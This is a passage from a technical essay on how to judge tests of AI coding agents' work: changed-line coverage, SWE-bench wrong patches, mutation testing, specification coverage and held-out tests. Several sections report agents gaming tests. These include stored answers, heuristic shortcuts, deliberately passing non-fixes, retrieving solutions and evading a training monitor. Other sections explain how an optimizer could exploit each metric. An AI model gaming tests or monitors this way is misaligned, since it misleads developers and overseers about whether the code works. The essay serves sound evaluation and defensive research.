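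Adding combinations reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler task. The researchers attribute the increase to conflicting demands on closely connected parts of the code. The gap barely changed on several other tasks, which suggests that the agents could not build the combinations even when they could see the tests.

The database result is imprecise because the task has only 11 held-out tests. Each is worth about 9 points, so an improvement of 26 points could come from three more passing tests. The gap between visible and held-out scores can also mislead. If the new visible tests are hard and the program fails some of them, its visible score drops and the gap shrinks, even if the program is no better. The gap can grow when the visible score improves and the held-out score stays the same. Comparing held-out scores directly would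 show more clearly whether the programs had improved.

Still, an agent can't fix a conflict between features that its tests don't reveal. A structural coverage report may not prompt anyone to add the missing test, such as one that combines membership with express delivery.

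## Adding tests for the code that a patch changes

Coding agents often change an existing program instead of writing a new one. Programmers call a set of changes a patch and usually submit it as a pull request, which other people review before merging it into the project. Coverage of the whole program is a poor guide to whether anyone tested the patch. If tests run 9,000 of a project's 10,000 executable lines and a patch adds 50 lines that no test runs, coverage falls only from 90% to 89.6%. A rule for patches works better if it counts only the changed lines:

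changed-line coverage = changed executable lines that the tests run ÷ changed executable lines.

The figure for this patch is 0%. The rule can catch a wrong patch only if the tests don't run all of it, so the rule's usefulness depends on how often that happens.

### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Much of the evidence on wrong patches comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from real problem reports ("issues") in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has one set of tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, and another that should pass both before and after. The agent gets the issue and the old code but doesn't see the tests, and its patch counts as correct if every test passes. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software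 developers checked for quality.

Researchers who work on automatic program repair had already learned to distinguish a plausible patch, which passes all the tests, from a correct one, which fixes the bug. Suppose the delivery function has the faulty express line, `fee = 10`, and a customer reports that a non-member's express order of 60 costs 10 instead of 15. Here are the developers' fix and a wrong patch:

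```python
fee = fee + 10                # the developers' fix
fee = 10 if member else 15    # a wrong patch
```

The developers add a test for the reported order. This test fails on the old code, but it and the four earlier tests pass with either patch. The five tests run the changed line for both members and non-members, so the wrong patch has full coverage. But a member's express order of 20 should cost 15, and the wrong patch charges 10.

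Some real wrong patches contain untested lines. One SWE-bench task is to make a curve-fitting function in the seaborn plotting library handle missing data. An IBM agent's patch dropped the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) exposed the mistake with a test in which only x had missing values. The original test had values missing from both. The patch passed that test, so the test cannot have reached the line that raises the error, and a coverage report on the changed lines would have shown that line as unexecuted.

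A test can also run the relevant line and still miss a bug, as in a task from the Django web framework. The patch had to send a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but 25 of the agents' patches did not. These patches still passed the original test because its password was already text. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) caught them by testing with a numeric password.

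### How much coverage adds

SWE-ABS, from March 2026, comes closest to measuring how many wrong patches are of each kind. It uses GPT-5 to write stronger tests for a benchmark in two stages.

The first stage starts with new tests based on the issue, the developers' fix and the existing tests. GPT-5 then revises any that depend on details of that fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a tool finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. It reports which of these lines the new tests don't run, and GPT-5 writes tests for them.

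In the second stage, GPT-5 writes up to two wrong patches per task that still pass the original tests. A majority vote of three model judgments determines whether each patch is relevant and behaves differently from the developers' fix. GPT-5 then adds tests that reject the wrong patches and loosens tests that reject a correct alternative.

The researchers applied the stronger tests to 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from the top 30 agents on the benchmark's leaderboard at the end of 2025, which used models up to Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.8%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

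| Tests in use | Tasks where a patch fails | Average drop in score | Patches rejected | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial new tests | 190 | 10.34 points | 1,551 | |
| Plus tests for unexecuted lines | 198 | 11.30 points | 1,695 | 144 |
| Plus tests against wrong patches | 251 | 14.56 points | 2,184 | 489 |

Yu, Cao and colleagues report the number of rejected patches only for the full method. The other two counts follow from the average drop, since 10.34% of 15,000 (30 agents × 500 tasks) is 1,551. The same calculation reproduces the totals they do publish.

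Coverage therefore accounted for 144 rejections, or 7% of the total. Those 144 were 23% of the 633 wrong patches that the initial tests had missed. The tests against wrong patches caught the other 77%.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. The initial tests came from a capable model told to cover as many unusual cases as possible, so they probably ran a lot of code that the developers' tests had missed. The 144 rejections therefore measure what coverage added to those initial tests rather than what it would add to the developers' tests alone. The researchers also didn't run the second stage without the coverage step, so the later tests might have caught some of the 144 patches anyway.

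The lines the tool counted also belonged to the developers' fix, whereas a rule for pull requests would count the lines in the agent's own patch. In the seaborn task, the unexecuted error line existed only in the agent's patch. Applying the rule to each patch separately might catch more such mistakes. But GPT-5 could check every expected value against the developers' fix, which a project doesn't have while the issue is still open.

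A cleaner experiment would start with the developers' tests, measure their coverage of the lines each agent changed, and compare correct with incorrect patches. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for judging test suites, would suit this experiment because it collects both correct and incorrect patches for each issue.

### How many rejected patches are really wrong

A new test can also reject a correct patch. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests tied to details of the developers' fix. One test required a displayed value to be at most 42 characters long, only because the developers had chosen that limit. The totals above reflect corrections to these tests, but the counts for the earlier stages may not. Leaving out the 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15%.

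It can be hard to decide whether an unusual patch is wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit called PatchDiff, which examined 877 passing patches from three systems. Running all the developers' tests, not just those the benchmark uses, showed that 68 were wrong. Generated tests found 260 that behaved differently from the developers' fix. The auditors checked 77 of those by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51. The 19.8% from SWE-ABS is therefore better evidence that wrong patches are common than of their exact rate.

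### Mistakes outside the changed lines

Yu, Cao and colleagues classified 100 of the rejected patches. They attributed 47 to wrong logic and 35 to fixes that handled only part of the issue.

Changed-line coverage is particularly weak at catching partial fixes. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a Django patch that passed because the tests checked only how a function escaped special characters. The complete fix also needed a change in the code that later processes web addresses, but no test reached that code. Because the patch did not change it either, a changed-line coverage rule would not have required a test for it.

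A stricter criterion, MC/DC, could help catch some of the logic errors. In another Django task, the "Save as new" button should appear for users who have permission to add records. One agent's patch also required permission to change existing records. MC/DC on the patch's condition would require a test with a user who may add records but not change them. The patch would fail that test if the expected result came from the issue.

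### Older studies and tests written by agents

*UTBoost* used GPT-4o to write additional tests but did not target unexecuted lines. It applied the tests to patches from agents that are now well out of date. It found 36 tasks with insufficient tests and reported 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had accepted, some of them because the benchmark's software misread test results in the log. On the tasks with insufficient tests, the new tests rejected 170 of 599 patches in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, and 92 of 584 in SWE-bench Verified.

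Yu, Cao and colleagues also ran the UTBoost tests on their 11,041 patches, and only 105 patches failed. The number of wrong patches a study finds evidently depends a lot on how hard its tests are to pass.

An agent working on a new issue usually has no developer-written tests for the fix, so it may write its own. In November 2025, *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* used 449 tasks to measure how misleading such tests can be. One system wrote the patches and another wrote tests from the issue descriptions, both using the same model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated tests, but 50 (22%) failed the projects' real tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33%) failed. Newer models may do better.

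The study also compared changed-line coverage for the Claude patches. Median coverage was 100% for patches that passed both the generated and the real tests, and below 80% for patches that passed only the generated tests. Requiring full coverage would therefore have flagged more than half of the bad patches and at most half of the good ones, which makes low coverage a useful warning. However, the published figures are barely consistent. The bad patches had a mean of 90%, and their median could be below 80% only if about half of them were close to 80% and the rest close to 100%.

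Coverage also played a part when the researchers let the model revise patches that had failed the generated tests. The model could change the program, the test or both, and the software scored each new pair by

reward = (F + P + C) ÷ 3,

where F is 1 if the test fails on the old code, P is 1 if it passes on the new code, and C is the test's coverage of the changed lines. With Claude, 22 more patches passed the generated tests, but 14 of them failed the real ones. The researchers suspect that the coverage term pushes patches toward the path that the generated test takes. They didn't run the process without that term, so the result doesn't show whether coverage was responsible.

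Low coverage can also reveal that a generated test has missed the problem. *Echo* (2026) found average changed-line coverage of 76.5% on tasks where its tests reproduced the issue, and 22.5% where they did not. Some of this difference is automatic, because a test that fails before a fix normally can't pass afterward unless it runs code that the fix changed.

### The benchmark's reputation now

SWE-bench Verified is no longer a trusted measure of the best models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after reviewing 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Of these, 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions, most often tests that rejected correct solutions. The leading models that OpenAI examined could also reproduce the fix or the wording of some tasks from their training data.

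OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Human reviewers judged "low-coverage tests" to be the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and a review assisted by AI agents found the same in 4.1%. "Coverage" here means how much of the requested feature the tests check, not how much code they run.

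Yu, Cao and colleagues found weak tests in 97 of the 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks they tried, a much higher share than OpenAI's reviewers found. Yu and Cao's team counted a task if any patch from 13 agents failed a new test, while OpenAI's reviewers examined only the 286 of 731 tasks that an automated filter had flagged.

These problems make it hard to rank models but matter less for comparing ways of finding wrong patches. A memorized fix is likely to be correct, so wrong patches may be more common on new tasks than in these studies.

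### Coverage of agents' pull requests

SWE-bench tasks come with tests for the fix, but ordinary pull requests often don't. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents. Of the 4,387 that changed the program itself, half included no changes to tests. The researchers could measure coverage for 1,877 merged pull requests, counting only the lines the agents added.

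| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with coverage results | 213 | 1,664 |
| Added lines that existing tests ran | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Pull requests in which the agent also changed tests | 64 | 605 |
| Their average coverage without the agent's test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Their average coverage with those changes | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Share in which the agent's test changes raised coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |

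In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, existing tests ran none of the added lines. The tests that agents added often missed these lines too. Among the Python pull requests whose test changes didn't raise coverage, about three quarters contained new tests that ran other code. Error handling was among the least tested code in both languages. Tests missed 81% of the added error-handling lines in Python and 86% in Java, although the Java figure is based on only 43 lines.

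The Python results may partly reflect problems in running the tests. Python normally executes a file's import lines when it loads the file, but the tests missed 58% of the added import lines, so many of the files never loaded. Some may have been untested scripts, and others may have had tests that could not start on the researchers' machines. Dipongkor and colleagues do not establish why the agents' tests missed so many of the lines they were supposed to check.

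Changes made without agents can also be poorly covered by tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, October 2026) cites a study of nine mature projects in which overall coverage rose over a decade while many individual patches remained poorly tested. The paper's own study compares 18,375 pull requests that show signs of agent involvement with 95,759 that show none, across 391 Java projects.

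Comparisons between agents and people can mislead if the two work on different projects. Overall, both groups changed tests in about 60% of pull requests. But for changes of the same size within the same project, the estimated rates were 55% for agent-supported pull requests and 46% for the others.

Milanese and colleagues measured coverage for 3,619 pull requests that included test changes, from the 95 projects where they could run the tests. In a typical project, tests ran 51.3% of the new lines in agent-supported pull requests and 48.1% in the others. The difference could be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from a 3-point disadvantage for agents to a 9-point advantage. The comparison excluded pull requests without test changes, so it doesn't show which group leaves more code untested overall.

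The agents' tests were also more likely to contain assertions. Of the tests added in agent-supported pull requests, 6.4% had no assertion or similar check, compared with 10.6% of the others. The researchers missed checks inside helper functions, which the human-authored tests called somewhat more often, and this may explain part of the gap.

### A rule on changed lines

At these levels of coverage, a rule requiring tests for changed lines would expose a lot of untested code. Even a very low minimum would have flagged most of the Python pull requests in the study by Dipongkor and colleagues unless the agents' own tests covered the untested lines, which they usually did not. The rule would probably catch more mistakes in such projects than the coverage step did in SWE-ABS, where every patch had already been run against tests written for that issue.

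The rule should count deleted lines as well as added ones. Otherwise, a patch that only deletes the delivery function's check for empty orders has no lines to cover. *Echo* and the overfitting study count a deleted line as covered if a test runs it in the old version. A test with an empty order would run the deleted `return 0` in the old version and fail on the new one, which charges 5. Counting deleted lines this way removes much of the incentive to delete inconvenient code, provided the agent can't change the test.

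A coverage rule for changed lines, like any coverage rule, does not measure whether tests contain assertions or whether those assertions are correct. Few of the agents' tests lack assertions, but this is only limited reassurance because the data come from ordinary development, not from agents under pressure to meet a coverage target. Someone other than the agent would still have to check the tests' expected values against the issue.

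## Mutation scores, coverage of the specification and held-out tests

A coverage rule can force an agent to run its code, but not to check the results properly. Three other measures could replace or supplement it. A mutation score falls when assertions are weak, coverage of the specification includes requirements that the code leaves out, and held-out tests check a program on cases its author couldn't see. All three are still proxies, and an optimizer may be able to satisfy them without writing better code.

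### Weak assertions

Requiring every test to contain an assertion doesn't achieve much, as this suite for the delivery function shows:

```python
def test_delivery_fee():
    assert delivery_fee(60, True, True) >= 0
    assert delivery_fee(0, False, False) >= 0
    assert delivery_fee(60, False, False) >= 0
    assert delivery_fee(20, True, False) >= 0
```

The suite has full statement, branch and MC/DC coverage. But none of the five mutants from the first section returns a negative fee, so the suite detects none of them and its mutation score is zero. The same calls with exact assertions detect three of the five.

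Schuler and Zeller proposed checked coverage, which takes less computation and counts a statement only if it influences a value that an assertion checks. A tool works backward from each assertion through the calculations and decisions that produced the value. Tests 1 and 2 together run all eight statements, but with exact assertions their checked coverage is 7/8. Test 1 replaces the standard fee with 0, so the line `fee = 5` influences neither result.

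Checked coverage gives the four calls without assertions a score of zero but the `>= 0` suite 100%, because every statement affects a fee that an assertion checks. Like observable MC/DC, it can detect missing assertions but not weak ones.

### Mutants and real faults

A mutation score is worth requiring only if tests that detect mutants also tend to detect real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined 357 real faults in five Java programs, using 230,000 mutants. They built 480 pairs of developer-written test suites, where the suites in each pair differed by one new or strengthened test that exposed the fault.

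In 258 of the pairs (54%), that test did not raise statement coverage of the classes that the developers later fixed. A team looking only at coverage would have had no reason to write it. Mutants were a better guide, as 73% of the faults were coupled to them. This roughly means that the test exposing the fault also detected mutants that the other tests had missed. Another 10% of the faults would have needed new or stronger types of mutant, for example to imitate swapped arguments like those in the `checkout` function. No suitable type existed for the remaining 17%, such as faults whose fix changed the whole algorithm.

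A stricter definition of coupling gives a lower figure. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* graded 32,002 mutants by how many tests failed and why. Only 51% of its 144 real faults had a strongly coupled mutant, and about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a fault.

*Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) found only weak correlations between mutation score and real fault detection among suites of equal size, partly because of the ceiling that Chen and colleagues described. But the suites with the highest mutation scores found significantly more faults than random suites of the same size. A modest target for the mutation score might therefore achieve little, especially since fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults and an optimizer could start with the mutants that are easiest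 to kill.

Most of the suites in these comparisons were not written to raise a mutation score. Just and colleagues also used EvoSuite, a search-based test generator, with three targets, including weak and strong mutation. Weak mutation requires only that a test make the mutant's internal state differ from the original program's, while strong mutation also requires the difference to affect something the test can observe.

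| EvoSuite's target | Average tests per suite | Suites that detected the fault | Different faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage | 21 | 21.1% | 156 of 352 |
| Weak mutation | 24 | 21.8% | 158 of 352 |
| Strong mutation | 171 | 24.1% | 152 of 350 |

Suites aimed at strong mutation were slightly more likely to detect the fault, but they had eight times as many tests, and together they found no more faults than the others. The tool dates from 2014, and a modern language model might make better use of the same target. Still, the advantage of mutants over coverage in Chen and colleagues' experiment may not carry over to generated tests, because it came from choosing among tests that developers had already written.

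Mutation testing can also reveal weak tests after coverage is complete. Baker and Habli (2013) applied it to airborne software in C and Ada that had already met its coverage requirements for certification. Surviving mutants showed weaknesses in the tests that coverage analysis and manual review had missed.

Meta has used a language model to write tests that detect mutants in thousands of Android classes. Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues report in *RM -RF* (2026) that engineers accepted more than 70% of these tests, many of which added no line coverage. The acceptance rate suggests that the tests were sensible, but it doesn't measure how many bugs they will catch.

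### Why a test that asserts a bug scores well

A mutation tool treats the existing program as correct. Suppose the programmer typed "or" instead of "and" in the delivery function's membership rule, and a generator records what the program does:

```python
assert delivery_fee(60, False, False) == 0   # the right fee is 5
```

The test passes on the faulty program. One of the most common types of mutant swaps "or" and "and", which here produces the correct function. That function returns 5, so the test fails, and the tool credits the generator with detecting another mutant even though the mutant fixed the fault.

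If the optimizer also writes the program, it can make mutants easier to detect. The lookup table from an earlier section stores the answers to Tests 1 and 3 and crashes on every other order. Changing any stored answer makes one of those tests fail. Changing any stored input does too, because the program can no longer find the entry. The table therefore scores 100% on such mutants, while the correct function scores 40% on its five mutants with the same two tests. A rule based on mutation scores would rank the table above the correct function, as a coverage rule did.

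Equivalent mutants, which no test can detect, are another loophole. No general procedure can identify them all, so a project that targets 100% has to allow exceptions. An agent that decides its own exceptions could label any difficult mutant equivalent.

### Training models to detect mutants

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write tests one at a time, rewarding each for the mutants it added to those already detected. For a new test t, the main term is

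Δ(t) = sum of w(m) over every mutant m that t detects and no earlier test detected,

where w(m) is larger for mutants in complicated code. A test that fails on the original program incurs a penalty. So does a test that detects nothing new, and that penalty grows as the suite gets longer. Useful tests also earn a bonus for specific assertions such as exact equality, which Zhu and colleagues capped to stop the model from piling up assertions.

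Unlike a coverage reward, this one would give the `>= 0` suite nothing. But the reward depends heavily on which mutants the tool makes. Of the five delivery mutants, Test 2 detects one, Test 3 detects two more, and Test 4 detects no others. Test 4 would therefore incur a penalty, even though it is the only test that catches code that waives the fee for every member. It would earn a reward only if the tool also made a mutant such as `total >= 0`.

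Zhu and colleagues started from the model CodeRM-8B. They then used the generated tests to choose the best of 10 or 20 candidate programs for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises.

| Model that wrote the tests | Mutants detected | Right program chosen from 10 | Right program chosen from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRM-8B | 45.5% | 45.7% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.7% | 44.5% | 55.5% |
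| MIST-RL | 74.0% | 48.8% | 62.8% |

Training raised the mutation score by 28.5 points, but it led to choosing the right program on only five more problems when there were 10 candidates and two more when there were 20. Qwen3-14B detected more mutants than CodeRM-8B but was worse at choosing programs. The mistakes language models make in these exercises may not look much like a changed operator or constant. Some tests were also wrong, and a wrong test can reject a correct program.

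Another model's mistakes can replace mutants. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and a second to write tests that those programs fail. They used two models because a single model doing both jobs could write easy tests for its own code. The second model can read each program and look for its weaknesses.

This could also encourage the test writer to produce incorrect tests. A test that wrongly expects a delivery fee of 99 fails every correct program, so it would look very effective. Wang and colleagues therefore ran every test on a reference solution. If the expected answer was wrong, they replaced it with the right one but gave the test no credit for validity. Half of the test writer's reward came from the share of valid tests and half from their difficulty.

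They compared this with a single model that wrote both programs and tests but could not see the programs while writing the tests. For the largest models, with 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Programs correct | Tests correct | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human-written tests | 70.4% | | |
| One model for both jobs | 70.4% | 35.1% | 55.6% |
| Code-A1 | 70.7% | 37.2% | 53.1% |

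Code-A1's mutation score was lower than the single model's at all three sizes tested, and its advantage came from writing more correct tests. Compared with human-written tests, it increased the share of correct programs by at most about one percentage point. Most of the generated tests still had mistakes, so Code-A1 needed a reference solution, which a team developing a new feature doesn't have.

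### Coverage of the specification

A mutation tool can't change code that nobody wrote, so a missing feature lowers neither the mutation score nor coverage. To notice a missing feature, someone has to start from what the program should do. In aviation, people do this by tracing tests to requirements. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, July 2026) automates a version of this tracing for programs that a language model writes from a prompt.

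One of their examples is a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m, rounds the result and converts it to binary. If n is greater than m, it should return −1. A faulty version leaves out that rule. Two tests of ordinary inputs give this version full statement coverage. A third test, with n = 7 and m = 5, adds no coverage but is the only one that exposes the mistake.

The method splits the prompt into sentences and treats each as a requirement. It then asks a language model whether a test follows from the whole prompt and records how surprised the model is by the answer "yes". This surprise is

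H = −log P(yes),

where P(yes) is the probability the model gives that answer. The method repeats the question while increasing the model's attention to one requirement, that is, how strongly the words of that sentence influence the answer. The test covers requirement Rᵢ if the surprise falls by enough:

H(with extra attention to Rᵢ) − H(normally) < τ,

where τ is zero or slightly negative. Prompt coverage is the share of requirements that at least one test covers. In the averaging example, the first two tests cover the sentences about averaging and rounding, and only the third covers the sentence about −1.

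Tambon and colleagues examined how prompt coverage relates to fault detection in suites of different sizes. They used HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, and faulty programs that a language model had written. Their statistical model has the form

log(p ÷ (1−p)) = a + bC + cn + dCn,

where p is the chance of detecting the fault, C is prompt coverage and n is the number of tests. Since d is negative, coverage matters less as the suite grows, and its effect reaches zero at n = −b/d. They report the gains at three tests, and the other two columns follow from their coefficients:

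| Benchmark | Model measuring coverage | Gain in detection from 0% to 100% coverage, 3 tests | Same gain, 5 tests | Tests at which the gain reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-Coder | 39 points | 21 points | about 9 |
| HumanEval+ | Gemma3 | 15 points | 5 points | about 6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 points | 2 points | about 8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Gemma3 | 9 points | 3 points | about 10 |

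The last column is only a rough guide. The formula predicts that coverage becomes harmful in larger suites, probably because its form is so simple. But most of the benefit seems to disappear by five tests, except in the first row. On LiveCodeBench there was little room for improvement, because the model's estimate of detection is already 86% to 88% with three tests and no prompt coverage. The effect might last longer in larger programs, which have more requirements, but the study doesn't test that.

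A second experiment started with faults that randomly selected tests had missed. GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, wrote additional tests. It received the faulty code with the unexecuted lines marked in one version of the experiment, and the prompt with the uncovered requirements marked in the other.

| | Code coverage, HumanEval+ | Prompt coverage, HumanEval+ | Code coverage, LiveCodeBench | Prompt coverage, LiveCodeBench |
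|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults triggered | 61% | 92% | 51% | 76% |
| Faults detected | 18% | 49% | 24% | 57% |

A test triggers a fault when it makes the faulty program behave differently from the correct one. On HumanEval+, the tests guided by code coverage triggered 54 faults but detected only 16, so their expected answers must often have been wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that models that read faulty code tend to copy its behavior into their assertions.

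The two versions differed in what the model read as well as in what the researchers marked, so the comparison is less favorable to prompt coverage than it first appears. A plain copy of the prompt, with no requirements marked, might have produced much of the improvement. Code coverage also led to the discovery of four faults on HumanEval+ and five on LiveCodeBench that prompt coverage missed.

An optimizer could raise prompt coverage without finding more faults. A test of express delivery covers the sentence "Express delivery adds 10" even if the order qualifies for free standard delivery, which hides the fault in the express line. Covering each sentence once also doesn't require tests that combine features, and many of the SpecBench programs failed on such tests. A generator might also learn to write comments or names that lead the model measuring coverage to count a test as relevant when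 it isn't. Tambon and colleagues did not train a generator on their measure, so their results don't show how easily one could exploit it.

A more basic problem is who controls the specification. Many agents expand a short request into a detailed plan before they start. If coverage is measured against that plan, an agent can raise its score by leaving out a difficult requirement, just as it can raise structural coverage by deleting untested code. The list of requirements should come from the user or from someone else who knows what the user wants.

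### Held-out tests

An agent can't write special cases for tests it has never seen. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) examines how well this protection works by giving agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, each in a folder with the problem statement, an empty solution file, the visible tests and a script to run them. The agents could read and edit everything in the folder. The researchers withheld a random 30% of the tests, up to ten tests per problem, and didn't tell the agents.

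The main comparison used Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now well behind the best models. Nine problems had tests that contradicted the problem statement or rejected valid answers. On the other 145, stored answers appeared in 2.1% of Claude Code's solutions, 0.7% of Codex's and none of Gemini's. Claude Code also wrote heuristic solutions to 21% of the problems, using shortcuts that work for many inputs, such as solving small cases properly and returning 0 for large ones.

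The published percentages correspond to these numbers of solutions for the 145 problems, with the three agents combined:

| Type of solution | Passed visible tests, failed a held-out test | Passed both |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | 2 | 0 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 |
| Honest attempt | 4 | 258 |

The held-out tests caught every program with stored answers that passed the visible tests, but only half of the programs that used heuristics. Nearly half of the programs they flagged were honest attempts that missed an unusual case or ran too slowly. These are false alarms for detecting reward hacking, but they correctly identify programs that don't work.

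Hidden tests withheld at random from a collection miss whatever the collection misses, and more visible tests wouldn't change that. If a shortcut fails on 5% of the inputs that the collection represents, it passes ten random hidden tests with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. SpecBench's held-out tests, which mostly combine features, are more demanding.

AI judges did better at detecting reward hacking. They read the problem and the submitted program and classified the solution as honest, heuristic or hacked. On the 145 problems, a GPT-5 judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes. Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests add little to such a judge. However, people reviewed only 27 suspicious solutions, so the results would not include any hack that every method missed. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and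 colleagues cite other work in which judges did much worse on larger projects.

### When the tests become a reward

Held-out tests lose some of their value if the optimizer can keep trying until it passes them. Suppose a wrong program has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the optimizer submits 50 independent wrong programs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Reinforcement learning also uses the results to change the model, so the model can learn what tends to pass without access to the tests.

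*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026; not the Rajan of the avionics studies) measured how often tests accept wrong patches. For 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Rajan asked models to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the issue, then compared the behavior of each passing patch with that of the developers' fix. On 22.4% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed but behaved differently from the fix. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, averaged over three runs.

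Those figures come from a determined attack by a model that could see the relevant tests and part of the real fix. Without that part of the fix, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. A patch that behaves differently also isn't always wrong. When the model could see part of the fix, the difference affected a case described in the issue on only 21.8% of tasks.

Ordinary training data contained fewer wrong patches. Rajan checked 873 agent solutions that had passed their tests, from a set used to help train an open coding model. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix on a case in the issue, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong. On the leaderboard of DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, reviewers confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that had passed, though Rajan treats this as a minimum.

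Adding tests can introduce new mistakes. When a language model wrote tests to reject the bad patches, 61.9% of the tests also failed on the correct patch. An AI judge then assessed whether the tests would block the patches they targeted. Rajan could check 61 of the judge's positive verdicts by running the tests, and only 31 were right. Judging whether a short program contains stored answers is evidently easier than predicting what a test will do in a large project.

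Rajan also applied the idea behind mutation testing to the graders of scientific tasks, corrupting correct outputs and checking whether the graders still accepted them. Five of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong results. The simpler attacks had failed on all five of these tasks, so they had not revealed these weaknesses.

Hidden tests don't protect against an agent that finds the real solution. *The Verification Horizon*, the June 2026 paper from the Qwen team, reports that a model retrieved solution material in 4.3% of its training attempts. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. A copied fix should pass any fair test, hidden or not, even though the model may have learned nothing about fixing bugs.

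The Qwen team added a monitor that examined the agent's commands, file access and network use, and penalized suspicious behavior. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that the model passed while triggering the monitor fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. The share it passed without triggering the monitor rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate therefore fell from about 69% to 61%, although more of the passes appeared legitimate.

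The same type of monitor supplied the penalty and measured the improvement, so the model may partly have learned to avoid behavior the monitor recognized. The team tried to reduce this risk by having a reviewer look for new shortcuts and update the monitor during training. They argue that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, and the jump between Rajan's two attackers is consistent with that.

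### What the optimizer must not control

| Requirement | Weakness it addresses | What the optimizer must not control | How it could still meet the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | Tests that run code without checking it properly | The expected answers, the choice of mutants and the exceptions for equivalent ones | Assert what a faulty program does |
| Coverage of the specification | Required code that nobody wrote | The list of requirements and the model that matches tests to them | Test each requirement separately, with inputs that hide the fault |
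| Held-out tests | Programs fitted to the visible tests | The hidden tests, access to the solution and the number of attempts | Find a shortcut that works on similar inputs |

An agent that writes both the program and its tests could optimize any of these scores directly. It would have less opportunity to do so if someone else used mutation scores and specification coverage only to improve the held-out tests. A separate team could write hidden tests from the user's requirements, look for requirements that no test covers, and use mutants to find weak assertions. SWE-ABS similarly used deliberately wrong patches to strengthen a benchmark's tests. The agent would receive only the final result, and the team would replace the tests once the agent had made many attempts.

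That arrangement costs more than a coverage rule, and the separate team, whether people or another language model, can still misunderstand what the user wants.
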